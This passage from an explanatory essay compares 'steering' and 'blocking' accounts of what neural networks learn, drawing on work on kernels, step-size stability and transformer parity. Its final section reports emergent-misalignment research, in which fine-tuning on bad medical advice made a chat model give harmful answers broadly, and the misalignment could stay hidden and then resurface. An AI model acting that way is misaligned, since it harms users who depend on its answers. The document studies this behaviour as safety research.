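If the first 100 patterns had equal eigenvalues, each would have a learnability of 0.54 with 54 examples. The bias raises the 10 favoured patterns to 0.90, which lowers the other 90 to 0.50.

The disfavoured patterns behave as steering predicts, and the excluded patterns behave as blocking predicts. But the law does not favour either hypothesis, because it also holds when some eigenvalues are zero. It shows that a bias towards some functions has to be a bias against others, much as Arthur argued that drive and constraint always occur together. In the law, though, the number of examples sets the total, rather than an assumed baseline of equal chances.

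Steering can also be so strong that it looks like blocking. Simon and colleagues use their law to explain why a large class of kernels has difficulty learning parity, which is whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even or an odd number of ones. If the task is to find the parity of 10 particular bits in a 20-bit string, there are 184,756 ways to choose the bits, each giving a different parity function. A kernel that treats all bits alike has to divide its learnability equally among these functions. With 1,000 examples, each function gets at most 1,000/184,756, or about half a per cent. The kernel would fail almost completely, but the limit rises with every additional example.

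In this setting, a real block leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Canatar and colleagues showed that this happens when part of the correct answer lies in patterns with an eigenvalue of zero. That part acts like noise, and over some range, more data can make the predictions worse. Noisy labels can have the same effect, so a rising error alone doesn't prove that something is blocked. The block also depends on the kernel staying constant, but in ordinary networks the kernel changes.

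### Minima too sharp for the step size

The clearest case of blocking in gradient descent comes from the step size. Near a solution, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. If the bowl has curvature a in some direction and the step size is η, each step changes the distance from the bottom as follows:

new distance = (1 − ηa) × old distance

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and a distance of 0.01 grows to about 33 after 20 steps, if the bowl extends that far. The limit is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here. Vardi notes that neither gradient descent nor its stochastic version can settle stably in a solution whose largest curvature is above this limit.

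The network that multiplies its input by two weights shows what this does and does not block. Weights of 2 and 0.5 and weights of 1 and 1 both give the correct output. For an input of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the largest curvature is w₁² + w₂², which is 4.25 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

| Step size | Highest stable curvature | Weights 2 and 0.5 | Weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
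| 0.4 | 5 | stable | stable |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | unstable | stable |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | unstable | unstable |

At a step size of 0.6, the limit excludes some parameter settings but not the function, which training can still reach with weights of 1 and 1. At 1.1, it excludes the function too, because no solution has a curvature below 2. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that, for linear networks in general, gradient descent cannot converge if the step size exceeds a critical value. The exceptions, such as starting exactly at a solution, have no chance of occurring with random starting values.

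Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature while training networks on all the data at each step. It usually rose until it reached 2/η. The parameters then began to swing back and forth and the loss jumped, but the curvature stayed at or just above that value and the loss continued to fall overall.

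They then tested whether the step size was limiting the curvature. After 6,000 steps at a step size of 2/200, where the curvature limit is 200, they cut the step size to 2/300, which raised the limit to 300. The curvature immediately began to rise and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability. In a different network trained with extremely small steps, the curvature rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

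This fits blocking well. Gradient descent was moving towards sharper solutions until the step size stopped it. A preference for flat solutions would not explain why the curvature began to rise as soon as the limit did. Label noise, by contrast, makes stochastic gradient descent drift towards flatter solutions without such a barrier.

But the limit depends on the step size and on momentum. A common schedule, which Liu and his co-workers also used, lowers the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001. For plain gradient descent, this raises the limit from 20 to 200 and then 2,000. Cohen and colleagues also found that the curvature does not level off at a fixed value in stochastic gradient descent, so the simple picture applies best when each step uses all the data.

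The functions that the limit excludes are harder to identify. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained with squared loss, a weighted total of how much the function bends can be at most 1/η − 1/2, where η is the step size. That is 9.5 at a step size of 0.1 and 99.5 at 0.01, so larger steps force smoother functions. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to networks with many inputs.

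Lowering the step size does not always help. Nacson and colleagues found a function that a network with one hidden layer can approximate arbitrarily closely if it has enough neurons, but stable solutions cannot do so at any fixed step size. This is about the closest the evidence comes to an absolute limit. However, a network with a second hidden layer can represent the same function at a stable solution, so the limit comes from the architecture, not from gradient descent in general.

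A large step size can also block memorisation. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that when the labels are noisy, every solution of a one-input network that fits them exactly is very sharp, so training with large steps cannot settle in any of them. This is consistent with the random-label experiments, which used much larger image networks and ordinary step sizes. Whether a network can memorise noise therefore depends partly on how an engineer trains it.

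### A function that transformers hardly learn

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can represent parity but have great difficulty learning it. Researchers have built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but could not reach that solution through training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped.

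| Function | Sensitivity for 100 bits |
|---|---|
| parity: is the number of ones even? | 100 |
| majority: are more than half of the bits ones? | about 8 |
| first bit: is the first bit a one? | 1 |

They proved that a transformer that is highly sensitive to its input must also be highly sensitive to its parameters. If a transformer of fixed size computes parity, then for long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to its parameters ruins its answers. Such solutions are isolated points in parameter space, surrounded by transformers that compute much less sensitive functions.

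*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) connects this to how a transformer might compute parity. Part of the network must convert something like a count of the ones into "even" or "odd", so its output flips each time the count goes up by one. A function that depends on more bits needs more of these flips and therefore more curvature.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each length. For parity, the solutions became steadily sharper as the inputs got longer. For the less sensitive functions, the solutions were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. During training on 25-bit parity, the sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. However, they discarded all runs that did not converge, so these results don't show how often training failed.

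Some runs succeeded at each of these lengths, so the difficulty hindered training without blocking it. Longer inputs bring it closer to a block. The curvature at a parity solution grows without limit as the inputs get longer, so for any fixed step size η, it exceeds 2/η beyond some length, and plain gradient descent can no longer settle there. A network trained on short strings also has to match the correct parameters exactly to work on strings of every length, and no real training run does that.

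Either a scratchpad or a different architecture removes the obstacle. With a scratchpad, the transformer writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. The solutions remained flat even for strings of about 300 bits. Recurrent networks, which read a string one bit at a time, also learn parity easily.

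So the claim that "transformers cannot learn parity" is false as stated. It is closer to the truth for a fixed transformer that must answer in a single step on ever longer inputs. Even then, Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path of training. It also covers only encoders, transformers that see the whole input at once, whereas most language models process text from left to right.

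### Narrow and general misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues describe how fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow field can make it broadly misaligned, so that it also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed before the discovery was published found this highly unexpected. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same researchers then asked why training doesn't just teach the model to misbehave in that one field.

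A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. The model still became generally misaligned when good advice from other fields was added and only a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. General misalignment disappeared only with about one bad example to twelve good ones, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

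The researchers had more success when they penalised the model whenever its predictions on questions and answers from other fields differed from those of the original chat model. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65 per cent of medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general ones. This shows that the model could both represent and reach the narrow solution.

But when the penalty was removed and training continued, the narrowly misaligned model became generally misaligned again. Adding the penalty while training a generally misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow. In both cases, the outcome depended on the pressure applied, as steering predicts. Blocking could describe the result only if the absence of the penalty counted as one of the conditions.

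In Liu's experiment, the network stayed near its bad start because plain training did not push it further once it fitted the labels. Here, by contrast, training moved away from the narrow solution, partly because that solution fitted the data less well. The general solution had a lower training loss with smaller changes to the parameters, and its loss rose more slowly when the researchers added random noise to those changes.

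At least part of the preference therefore comes from the loss itself rather than from an implicit bias. In the discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions before it gives bad advice, and it incurs a high loss whenever it fails to recognise one.

For example, suppose the general model always gives the bad answer in the training data a probability of 0.5. The usual loss for language models is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 here. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on 95 per cent of the questions but only 0.001 on the 5 per cent it fails to recognise. Its average loss is higher, at 0.83, because its large losses on those few questions outweigh its advantage on the rest.

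A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researcher presented the explanation as a guess, so it remains uncertain why the general solution has the lower loss. The findings also come from one kind of bad advice, and the absence of general misalignment was observed on only one set of test questions.

The two framings suggest different ways to avoid the general solution. If training steers towards it, the remedy is to push the other way for as long as training lasts, and to check again after any later fine-tuning. The strength of the push also matters. With a weaker penalty, some models seemed to have no general misalignment, but the penalty had only hidden the tendency, which appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

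An engineer who thinks in terms of blocking would instead try to make the general solution impossible. Earlier work had found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment, and shown that removing it reduces misaligned behaviour. The engineer might prevent fine-tuning from using this direction at all. If that worked, a continuing penalty would be unnecessary.

However, a restriction has to block every route that training could take to the general solution. In one set of runs, three directions accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the parameters during training, yet they were not enough to reproduce the misaligned behaviour. It is therefore unclear which directions an engineer would have to block, and blocking too many might prevent the model from learning the narrow task. Training moved back to the general solution as soon as the penalty was removed,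 so an engineer who tries a restriction should keep testing for general misalignment.
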